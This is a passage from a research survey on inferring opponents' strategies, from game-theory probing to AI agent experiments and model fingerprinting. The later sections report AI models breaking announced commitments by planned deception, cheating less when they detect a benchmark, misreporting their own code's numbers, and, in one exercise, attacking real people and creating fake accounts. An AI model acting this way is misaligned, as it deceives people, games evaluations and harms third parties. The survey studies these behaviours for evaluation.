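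Chakraborty and Stone also used counterparts that learn by gradually shifting their action probabilities towards whatever currently pays more. In the game of chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other yields. Their prober got the counterpart to yield in every run, earning 4 to the counterpart's 2. When these counterparts played each other, either side could end up yielding. Although the counterparts were learning, each step depended mainly on their current strategy and the last few rounds, so the prober could treat them almost as reactive.

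This approach needs a limit on the counterpart's memory. Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents*, point out that if an agent uses the entire history of play, a prober sees each history only once, so it can't prove anything about the agent's rule within a single game. Their later algorithm requires an upper limit on the memory length but not the exact length.

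The prober must also have time to see each relevant history often enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, one round has four possible outcomes, so a memory of k rounds gives 4^k histories. *Targeted Opponent Modeling of Memory-Bounded Agents* (Chakraborty, Agmon and Stone, 2013) also addresses this exponential growth. Suppose the prober needs 20 observations per history and knows only that the memory is at most five rounds. Covering every five-round history would take at least 20,480 rounds. The 2013 algorithm only has to cover histories of the true length, so against tit-for-tat, which remembers one round, the minimum is 80 rounds.

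Finally, the prober must be able to undo its mistakes. Within a single game, one test defection permanently ends a grim trigger player's cooperation. Chakraborty and Stone (2008) offer a remedy for a prober that meets a series of counterparts from a population using the same or a similar strategy. Each new counterpart starts with no history of defection, while the prober keeps what it learned from the others. If they are all grim trigger players, the prober loses one cooperative relationship and can preserve the rest. If the population mixes grim trigger players with unconditional cooperators, the prober must defect against each new counterpart to identify its type.

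In a test of this idea, the learner met 20 counterparts for 100 rounds each. It spent the first 20 rounds building a model of each one, then looked for a match among the models it had stored. Overall, it earned more than agents that used any of the counterparts' own strategies.

The 2013 algorithm guarantees nearly the best possible payoff against agents within the memory limit. Against any others, it falls back to guaranteeing close to the *security value*, the payoff a player can obtain whatever the others do. An earlier paper, *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory*, also combined a near-best response with a guaranteed minimum. Chakraborty and Stone note that any algorithm that fully exploits one class of agents can itself be exploited by another class, so a prober needs some protection of this kind.

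### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Language models can write a counterpart's rule as ordinary computer code, which can express far more than a small automaton or a table of recent histories. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could recover a hidden program this way. The 75 target programs, 29 to 443 lines long, were players that other language models had written for tournaments in five games: poker, a snake game, a territory game and two games of robot combat.

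The model acting as prober had no access to the target's code. In each of five stages, it received records of the target playing 20 different opponents. It could also write up to five opponents to elicit a particular response, and it revised its reconstruction as evidence came in. In one run of the snake game, GPT-5 found that the target usually moved towards the nearest food, then looked for positions where two moves would bring the target equally close to the food, to test how it broke ties.

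Rahmani and colleagues placed each reconstruction in new situations from the target's own games and measured how far its actions were from the target's. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small error, while folding counts as a large one. A simple starter program sets the initial distance from the target, and a model's score is the share of that distance it closed. With the same basic tools, the twelve models scored from 34% to 72%, with GPT-5 highest. GPT-5.5 reached 83% with a more capable coding tool and more reasoning.

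Most of this success came from watching. For four models, Rahmani and colleagues ran the experiment with and without probes. The table shows the average remaining distance, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | With probes | Watching only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but the average improvement was only 0.013. Results in three of the five games varied considerably from run to run, so only DeepSeek's gain looks substantial. A better tool and more reasoning together reduced GPT-5.5's distance from 0.15 to 0.08, a larger effect than probing had on any of the four models.

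Watching was probably so informative because 20 varied opponents already put the target in many different situations. Probes also have to run and be well designed. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive long enough to show the target in varied positions, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Probing might matter more when the prober sees only a narrow range of ordinary behaviour.

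Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether a reconstruction helped a challenger win. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets in four of the games, given either no information about the target's code, the reconstructed code or the true code. In all conditions, the models saw the results and could revise their programs over five rounds. Every model won more often with the reconstruction than with no information about the code, and more often still with the true code.

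Weaker models gained the most. GPT-5 initially did much better when it knew the true code, but the gap shrank as the version without the code learned from its own results. The experiment used the targets that the models had reconstructed most accurately, so it probably overstates how useful a typical reconstruction is.

The targets were fixed programs that responded to the state of the game. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that these programs did not adapt between games, hide their strategies or react to being probed. The scores therefore measure how well language models can work out a complicated but fixed rule. A strategic target could recognize a motionless opponent as a probe, since no serious competitor would submit one, and play differently against it than in the tournament.

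### From a forecast to a better reply

In poker, the prober cannot see the cards that explain its counterpart's actions. Ganzfried (2025) writes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. The safe alternative is to play an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average but which does not fully exploit an opponent's mistakes.

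In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network to move between the two approaches in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. In the first phase, the network learned to predict opponents' actions while the agent played the equilibrium strategy. The agent made a random move 15% of the time so that the network would see how opponents respond to unusual play. In the second phase, the network learned to imitate the best response to each opponent, but stayed closer to equilibrium against opponents with fewer weaknesses. During a match, the network receives the history of play and running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations.

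Caen and colleagues tested the network on 12 opponents that it had not played in training. On average, it earned 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy would have with the same cards. The big blind is a standard unit of stakes in poker. Much of this average came from a gain of 0.821 against one wildly aggressive opponent. Without that opponent, the average gain was 0.041.

Against an opponent that played the equilibrium strategy, the network did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play. If all opponents were either equilibrium players or drawn evenly from the 12 weaker ones, the weaker ones would therefore have to make up more than about a third of opponents for the network to do better than equilibrium play.

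The network's worst result, a loss of 0.171 relative to equilibrium play, came against an opponent that called moderately too often. Caen and colleagues suggest that the network bluffed too much against a player that rarely folds. They conclude that the agent must learn how to respond to its predictions as well as how to make them accurately.

Caen and colleagues made all 12 opponents by distorting the equilibrium strategy in the same way as for the training opponents. Each opponent played a fixed strategy that included random choices. The results therefore show that the network can recognise and exploit new opponents of the kind it was trained on. Caen and colleagues leave opponents that change strategy during a match to future work.

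Such an opponent could use the running counts to mislead the network. Suppose it folds in half of its first 200 decisions and then in only 10% of the next 50. Its overall folding rate would still be 42%, which would make bluffing look far more profitable than it had become. The network also receives the individual actions as input, so it might detect the change, but its training included no opponent that behaved this way.

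## Experiments with language-model agents

In Rahmani and colleagues' experiments, language models reconstructed hidden programs that could not recognise a probe. A language-model counterpart might recognise one, and its behaviour may also depend on the wording of the task, the other agents present and earlier rounds, so it may have no lasting type to infer. Several experiments use language models as the prober and measure how well they infer the type of an opponent whose type is fixed.

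### What a model encodes and what it does

Sobotka and colleagues, whose two-type task supplied the earlier worked example, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These models are small or old by late-2026 standards, but their public weights gave the researchers access to their internal states. The models played repeated two-action games against opponents with fixed action probabilities. They also played three-player poker and The Chameleon, where the other players were also language models. In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word, and the group tries to identify the one who doesn't.

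The researchers measured what each model had inferred by asking it directly and by training a linear decoder to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal state just before it acted. Interpretability researchers call such a decoder a probe, but it reads the prober's own state and does not test the counterpart. Across 800 repeated games, 400 poker hands and 230 games of The Chameleon, the decoder was more accurate than the model's own answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder decoder.

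A decoder might do the inference itself, using information that the model merely passes along. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of decoder on the raw game information. It performed nearly as well as the original decoder only on the opponent's action frequencies, which require little more than counting. On the opponent's type it stayed near chance, so the models must have done part of that inference.

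With two candidate types like those in the worked example, the larger models named the right type more than 75% of the time. Even a prober that applied Bayes' rule perfectly to 11 rounds of that example would be right only about 88% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type's behaviour also depended on whether a round was blue or red, even though the colours made the types easier to tell apart in the earlier example. When the types differed only in their payoffs, accuracy was sometimes near chance.

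The models' updating also got worse during a game. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's log odds with the change Bayes' rule prescribes. In the repeated games, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. In the worked example, a prober whose updates were half the correct size throughout would need about 22 rounds instead of 11 to become 95% sure. It would also be slow to notice a change in its counterpart's behaviour, although the opponents in these games never changed theirs.

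The opponent's first and most recent actions were also easier to decode from Llama's internal state than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a game and defecting in the middle, but they did not test such an opponent.

Even when the models had inferred something useful, they often failed to act on it. In about 95% of the repeated games, a model would have earned more by playing the best response to its own decoded belief. Llama's play closed about a third of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the rest.

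The 95% figure measures how often a better reply was available, not how much more it would have earned. It also depends on the opponents' probabilities being fixed, because a best response to current beliefs does not reduce later payoffs if the opponent never reacts. But the prompt said that players might adapt, so some of the lost payoff may reflect caution that would have been sensible against an adaptive opponent.

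When the researchers shifted a model's internal state towards a different belief about the opponent, its play in the repeated games moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the model's actions considerably but did not reliably improve its payoff.

The larger models chose the best response most often in the version where the opponent's type was hardest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the payoffs and past actions without working out the type. In hide-and-seek experiments, Xie and colleagues similarly found that a model could do well against an opponent it predicted badly.

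### Making the inference a separate step

Asking a model to record its conclusions may help if it has the evidence but doesn't use it. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, rate its partner on eight traits, such as trustworthiness and reliability, and consult the ratings before its next action. The baseline was the same model, instructed to reason about the same history without rating anyone.

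Each opponent was a script that chose to cooperate with one fixed probability and successfully carried out its choice with another. The model played 50-round matches against these scripts in the prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt, where cooperation gives the highest payoff, but only if both players choose it. Abdurahman and colleagues scored the model's judgements from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and false identifications. For recognising cooperative opponents, the ratings raised the score from 0.43 to 0.73 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 0.52 to 0.81 in the stag hunt. They also reduced the payoff lost relative to optimal play by 42% and 77%, respectively. In more realistic team tasks, they improved performance by 3% to 29%.

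The baseline did worst when the scripts were noisy and cooperated either 15% or 85% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored 0.02 for recognising cooperation, compared with 0.49 with the ratings. Yet each action was strong evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, so a Bayesian prober's odds would exceed 19 to 1 once it had seen two more of one action than of the other.

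*EpiAgent* (2026) describes a way to train a model to infer another player's type. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, played bargaining and poker games against copies of itself. Each player's prompt gave it a persona, such as a patient or urgent bargainer, or an aggressive or cautious poker player. Before acting, the model guessed the other player's persona. Training rewarded guesses that raised the probability of the other player's next move (the likelihood in Bayes' rule), without ever revealing the true persona. These rounds alternated with rounds that rewarded success in the game.

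The trained agent earned more on average than three prompting-only methods and the same model trained only to earn rewards. As a buyer, it averaged 0.092, compared with 0.041 for the reward-only model, on a scale where 0 is the highest price the buyer should accept and 1 is its target price. As a seller, it averaged 0.321, compared with 0.248. A version that guessed the persona but was not trained on its guesses averaged 0.204 as a seller, so adding a guessing step was not enough without training the model to guess well.

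To measure how much the guesses mattered, the experimenters replaced them after training with random guesses or with the truth. The table shows the trained agent's average reward against one of the prompted opponents:

| Persona the agent acted on | Buyer | Seller | Poker, moving second | Poker, moving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| Its own inference | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
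| True persona | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

In three of the four roles, the agent's own inference gave it 70% to 80% of the benefit of knowing the truth. In the fourth role, as a seller, it got less than a quarter of that benefit.

These results favour keeping inference separate from action, as Kang's simulations did with a fixed list of strategies. But Abdurahman and colleagues' scripts did not respond to the model's actions, so the model had no reason to probe them. The opponents in the *EpiAgent* experiments all ran on the same base model as the prober, which makes that model's estimate of their likely moves unusually reliable. Each opponent also kept the same persona for the whole match, and no experiment rewarded an opponent for disguising its persona.

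### Looking for a stable type

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, observed how models behaved across different games without assigning them personas, so they could not know in advance that there was a type to find. They placed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five for 10 rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced in turn what they would do, and then chose their actions in private. The agents then saw the results and rated how far they trusted each of the others, and these ratings became part of the next round's instructions.

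The six games created different incentives to mislead. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal while the others order cheap ones. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so all players benefit from coordinating. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model:

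| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

The 0% figure belongs to Claude and the 98.6% figure to Llama, though the paper's summary gives them as the range for a single model. Each model's honesty still varied widely, so a prober that measured it in one game could be badly wrong about the next.

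This does not rule out a stable type in the economists' sense. An agent that always maximised its own payoff would also be honest where the players' interests coincide and dishonest where they conflict. GPT-5.2 fits that description at the extremes, since it was most honest in the weakest-link game and least honest in the diner's dilemma.

Llama's behavior is harder to explain. In the diner's dilemma, it broke its announcements about as often as GPT-5.2 but in the opposite direction. The GPT agents ended up ordering the expensive meal every round and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced expensive meals, then ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99 each. A prober that recorded only the rate of broken announcements would put both models in the same category, although only the Llama agents cooperated.

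The behaviour also changed during a game. When Claude agents played the diner's dilemma together, they broke 100% of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must bear a cost to save the group, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements at first and more than 30% by the fifth round. Shi and colleagues note that changes like these may reflect learning or just a response to the growing prompt. In either case, likelihoods from the first round would soon mislead a prober.

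A model's behavior also depended on its partners. A single Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. If the other four always ordered the expensive meal, the Llama agent would earn 2 by doing the same and −1.8 by ordering the cheap one. On that assumption, its averages imply that it ordered the cheap meal in about 52% of rounds with Claude and 31% with GPT, and the other diners' payoffs fit the same percentages. With copies of itself, it ordered the cheap meal almost every time.

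Shi and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as nonbinding. This fits the results from the mixed groups, but it does not explain why Llama agents kept ordering cheap meals after hearing their copies announce expensive ones.

When Claude and GPT agents dined together, they all ordered the expensive meal in every round. About 90% of their announcements were false in the first round, but none were by the fourth. Their average trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. A prober testing for honesty would have seen their behavior reverse, even though their level of cooperation never changed.

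### Planned deception and sensitivity to framing

The agents' private plans are the clearest evidence of strategic hiding in these experiments. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned more than 90% of its broken announcements in advance, with one action to announce and another to take. Falsely announcing a cheap meal had an obvious purpose, since it could persuade others to order cheaply.

However, the agents hid their next action, which is narrower than their type. Llama also planned most of its broken announcements in the same game, but announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one brings no obvious advantage, so planning a false statement is not enough to show a strategic purpose. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements, so a broken announcement does not show that the agent planned to break it.

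Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation behind an action. They told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked them separately what they would announce and what they would do, which may have prompted some of the deception.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* raises a broader objection to experiments of this kind. It argues that current agents respond strongly to changes in framing that leave the game unchanged, and that classic games probably occur in their training data. Many agents also pursue goals poorly, so an agent may appear to cooperate only because it fails to see how to exploit the other player. In the chain-store model, the entrants can assume that a weak incumbent gives in because it prefers to. If the incumbent might also have misunderstood the game, giving in is weaker evidence about its payoffs.

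The essay proposes using many different tasks to study separate properties of an agent, such as how it discounts the future, whether it keeps costly commitments and whether it expects its reputation to matter. This would help a prober, because those properties determine how long a counterpart will keep up an imitation. But the foundation acknowledges that a property may appear with some partners and not with others, as Llama's ordering did.

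Framing affects some results less than others. Sobotka and colleagues presented the repeated games as financial decisions and found the same gap between decoded and stated beliefs. The gap also persisted when the action labels and the order of the prompt changed. The models' ability to infer an opponent's strategy was therefore fairly stable, at least across these variations.

### Partners with a visible record

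A counterpart has reason to protect its reputation only if others treat it according to its record. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how six language models responded to other players' records in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game. They told each model to maximise its own points, and scored the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

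In one-off games, the recent models nearly always defected, and the average score was 0.07. The average rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. The models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation as a way to increase their own payoff. This behaviour was strategic but did not require concealment. A prober that saw only the repeated games might conclude that a model was disposed to cooperate, and would then be wrong about how it played one-off games.

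Visible records helped much less. Partners changed every round, and each player could see what its new partner had done in the last three rounds. The average score was 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when the record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory, that extra information is valuable because it lets an observer distinguish an agent that defects to punish a defector from one that simply defects.

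The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Only partners in the first round lacked a record, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation as play continued. If it does reflect how the models respond to records, an agent has a reason to discard its history and return as a newcomer.

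Under the reputation rules, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, more than under any other rules. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models had to work out what a record predicted without any agreed norm for reading it. Presenting the records differently might produce better results.

The models also did not respond to the prospect of future rounds as reputation theory would suggest. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma from 70% to 90%. This made little difference when the same players met repeatedly, and the theory does not require one, since cooperation can be an equilibrium there whenever the chance is at least 50%. But when partners varied and could see each other's records, the models cooperated less when more rounds were likely, although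 a longer expected future should have made a good record more valuable.

### Counterparts that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes whether a model recognises a test from whether its behaviour changes as a result. The post cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's testing. In 43% of automated audits, an analysis of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic reports little or nothing in the card about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A prober needs to know the direction and size of this effect to correct its likelihoods.

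*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such a change directly in a small experiment. Two of Anthropic's models worked on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this line and in 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

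These percentages show how much favourable evidence can weaken when a model recognises a test. Suppose a prober observes ten clean test runs and wants to distinguish a model that never takes shortcuts from one that takes them in 34% of ordinary runs. If the second model behaved the same way in tests, those runs would multiply the odds on the first model by (1 ÷ 0.66)^10, or about 64. If it recognises the tests and takes shortcuts in only 7% of them, the correct multiplier is (1 ÷ 0.93)^10, or about 2.

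The experiment used one artificial task and took only a few days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They show that the model is sensitive to context but don't establish strategic hiding, because the extra line may have either led the model to conceal a tendency from its evaluators or reminded it that cheating was unwelcome. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling the model each time that it was being tested while varying the consequences of a bad result. If the model is protecting its reputation, its behavior should change with those consequences.

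On a wider set of tasks, peralice found that Fable 5.2 seldom cheated, but in some runs where it did, it misreported the numbers its own code used, which is closer to concealment. At first, peralice believed the model's account and suspected that the automated graders were wrong. A prober that relies on a counterpart's description of its own work could make the same error.

A model can also wrongly believe it is in a simulation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

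Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. As in the original incident, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5. Anthropic reviewed several other incidents and likewise found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

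The model behaved worse when it believed that nobody real was involved, whereas a restaurant that recognises an inspector behaves better than usual. It is unclear how much this belief mattered, since the model often attacked even where its answers acknowledged the harm. As in Sobotka and colleagues' games, what the model said when asked was a poor predictor of what it did.

In the most serious case, the model used deception, creating fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. But these findings do not show that it tried to influence its evaluators' conclusions about it, which it would have to do to hide strategically from a prober.

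Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognises that it is being tested. In September, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

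Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the examinations of the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Only a situation that the model does not take for a test could distinguish the two explanations, and such situations become harder to construct as models get better at recognising tests.

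## Identifying the model behind a deployed agent

Recognising which language model runs an agent is easier than finding out how the agent behaves when it does not suspect a test. The model counts as a type because it usually stays the same throughout an encounter, and identifying it is the most developed practical form of type inference. The prober compares the agent's behaviour with *fingerprints*, statistical patterns it has recorded from known models.

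Asking an agent which model it runs on is unreliable. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models what they were, ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers gave the exact model, and 89 named the wrong model or the wrong company. Claude Sonnet 5 answered "GPT-5" all ten times, so even a consistent answer can be false.

### Questions without a right answer

Many websites use a small puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, to keep automated programs out. In Yan and colleagues' method, CAPTA, the website asks multiple-choice questions about preferences instead, because models of similar ability would often answer knowledge questions the same way but differ in what they prefer.

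The first step is to find questions that bring out these differences. Two language models wrote 275 candidate questions, and seven models suggested possible answers to each. For each answer, Yan and colleagues calculated the share of the seven models that suggested it. A question's score is 1 minus the average of these shares, so it is 0 if all seven models suggest the same answers and 6/7 if no two suggest the same one. Yan and colleagues kept the 30 highest-scoring questions for the next step.

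The second step is to remove answers that too many models choose. When four models were asked to choose a board-game token, they all picked the meeple, a small wooden figure, in all 20 trials. Without the meeple on the list, each tended to choose a different token. For each question, another language model removed options over up to 12 rounds and kept a change if it improved at least two of three measures. The main measure was the expected information that one answer gives about which of the seven models produced it. On average, this rose from about 1.2 bits to 1.8, while singling out one model in seven takes 2.8 bits.

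Yan and colleagues then asked each model the same questions repeatedly, usually about 50 times, and counted its answers. If a model chose an option c times in T trials, and the question has J options, they estimate the probability of that choice as

(c + 1) ÷ (T + J).

Without the added 1, an option the model happened not to choose would have a probability of zero, and a single such answer would rule the model out permanently.

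Finally, when an unknown agent answers the questions, the website calculates a score for each model on its list:

score of model m = log P(answer 1 | m) + log P(answer 2 | m) + …

The method selects the model with the highest score. This is Bayes' rule with equal priors, and it assumes the answers are independent given the model.

### An example with two models

Yan and colleagues report 20 trials of two such questions, each with six options. Asked to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe 20 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice. For the board-game token, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the knight 19 times and the cube once, and Claude Sonnet 5 picked the thimble every time. The formula gives these probabilities:

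| Answer | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Likelihood ratio in favour of GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 21/26 | 3/26 | 7 |
| Elephant | 1/26 | 19/26 | 1/19 |
| Knight | 20/26 | 1/26 | 20 |
| Thimble | 1/26 | 21/26 | 1/21 |

Suppose an agent answers "giraffe" and "knight". Using natural logarithms, GPT-5.6 Luna scores −0.21 − 0.26 = −0.48, and Claude Sonnet 5 scores −2.16 − 3.26 = −5.42. The difference of 4.94 corresponds to odds of 140 to 1 in favor of GPT-5.6 Luna, the product of the odds from "giraffe" (7 to 1) and "knight" (20 to 1). If the agent answers "elephant" and "knight", the odds are 20 to 19, so the website needs to ask more questions.

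Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the references were collected under the same conditions as the test and one answer does not influence another. Yan and colleagues tested a website that puts ten questions into a single request but uses references from questions asked one at a time. Average accuracy for seven models was 87% after one batch and fell to 73% after two, with one model never identified correctly. When the references were also recorded in batches, accuracy was 98.7% after one batch and 99.7% after two. A prober with the wrong likelihoods can therefore become less accurate as it collects more answers.

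### How accurate CAPTA is

In the main test, Yan and colleagues set aside one recorded answer to each question, built the references from the other 50 and tried to identify the model. They repeated this 1,000 times. Across 25 models from ten families, accuracy averaged 91.7% with five questions and 99.0% with ten. The repetitions reused the same recorded answers, so they do not measure how much accuracy would vary with new ones.

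Successive versions of a model were often the hardest to tell apart. With ten questions, the method misidentified Grok 4.5 as Grok 4.6 in 6.0% of cases and Grok 4.6 as Grok 4.5 in 4.6%. With 21 questions, both error rates were 0.5% or lower. The questions also worked on models that Yan and colleagues had not used to choose them. With ten questions, accuracy averaged 98.8% for 18 such models, compared with 99.7% for the seven they had used. Each new model still needs its own reference, which costs about $4.50 to $17 to record.

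An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and carries out its actions. Yan and colleagues combined seven models with four widely used harnesses and had each agent look up the weather. Average accuracy in identifying the model was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. One harness, OpenClaw, adds a notice not to trust outside content. With that harness, accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 was 67.1% with ten answers and 96.5% with 30.

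The subject of the task can also change a model's preferences. Asked to choose a museum exhibit in a neutral setting, MiniMax M3 picked the dinosaur in 24 of 51 trials. When the task was about flights, it picked something related to space nine times out of ten. Even so, references from the neutral setting identified models in the flight task with 98.9% accuracy, because most of the other answers changed less.

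Some agents will run a model not on the list, so Yan and colleagues had the method label an agent "unknown" when even the best match was poor. With 20 listed models, five unlisted ones and 30 questions, it classified 89.9% of the unlisted cases as unknown and correctly identified 94.7% of the listed ones. If half of visiting agents ran unlisted models, roughly one in ten of the model names it returned would be wrong.

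### Watching a browser

A website can also identify a model without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models each attempt 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses. They trained a classifier on half the tasks and tested it on a quarter.

Accuracy here is the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's sessions and rarely attributes other models' sessions to it. The paper's headline score of 96% is for one model on one set of tasks. The average over all 14 models was 73% to 79%, depending on the tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The classifier also needed far more data than CAPTA's ten answers. Its average score was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

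These fingerprints depend heavily on the conditions in which the website recorded them. For six models, the classifier scored 80% to 83% when the harness was the same in training and testing. When the harness differed, it scored 10% to 21%, about the same as guessing. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised the score to between 74% and 81%. A classifier trained on one website also scored only 26% to 30% on the other.

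Changing the instructions had a similar effect. When Lugoloobi and colleagues told four models to follow a fixed procedure when shopping, the existing classifier's score fell from 92% to 44%. Retraining it on sessions with the new instructions raised the score to 96%, because the models' habits had changed but still differed from one model to another.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found unlisted models much harder to detect than they were in CAPTA. They measured how often the classifier rated a session from an unlisted model as less familiar than one from a listed model, where chance is 50%. Most results were above 60%, but the figure was as low as 38% for Seed 2.0 Lite, one of the easiest models to recognise when it was on the list. A distinctive model can evidently resemble a listed model closely enough for the classifier to accept the match.

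### Test tasks for coding agents

A customer may want to identify a model because a service could charge for one model and run another. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, check for this with a system called LIDAR, which gives a coding agent three small programming jobs. Each job comes in two versions that differ in one condition:

- In the first job, only one version tells the agent to run the tests after fixing a bug.
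- In the second, one version makes the first test run fail for a temporary reason.
- In the third, one version includes an outdated test that contradicts the instructions.

The six runs produce one fingerprint of 272 measurements, such as whether the agent checks its work after the last edit and whether it investigates a failure or just tries again. In one round of the first job, DeepSeek V4 Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file before replying, and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. The finished code alone would not show these differences.

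LIDAR accounts for correlations between its measurements. If agents that run more tests also tend to reread more files, it treats the two habits as partly the same evidence. It compares each new fingerprint with 15 earlier ones from each model, recorded with the same harness.

Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on 24 models from eight families. Its accuracy was 91.4%, 96.3% and 98.9% with the three harnesses. The best of three methods based on what models write was 67% to 81% accurate with the same harnesses. Removing the job with the outdated test reduced LIDAR's accuracy the most, by about 7 percentage points.

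When some models were missing from the list, LIDAR misidentified an unlisted model as a listed one in 12% to 15% of cases. It correctly identified 71% to 76% of listed models and rejected or misidentified the others. The customer in these tests controls the harness and can record references for it. Wang and colleagues have not tested the method on agents with an unknown harness.

### Agents that attack computer systems

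The target of an attack cannot control the attacker's harness or question its model. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, set up decoy systems that offer an attacking agent something valuable, such as login details. To get it, the agent must state which model it runs on and write several short documents, for example a plan for undoing a change. The decoy accepts the stated name if it looks genuine and otherwise compares the writing style with samples from known models.

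In tests with 15 models, combining stated names with writing style identified the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks. The figure stayed in that range when the style samples came only from other harnesses or other kinds of attack. Stated names alone identified the model in 84% to 90% of attacks, and writing style alone did so in 36% to 54%.

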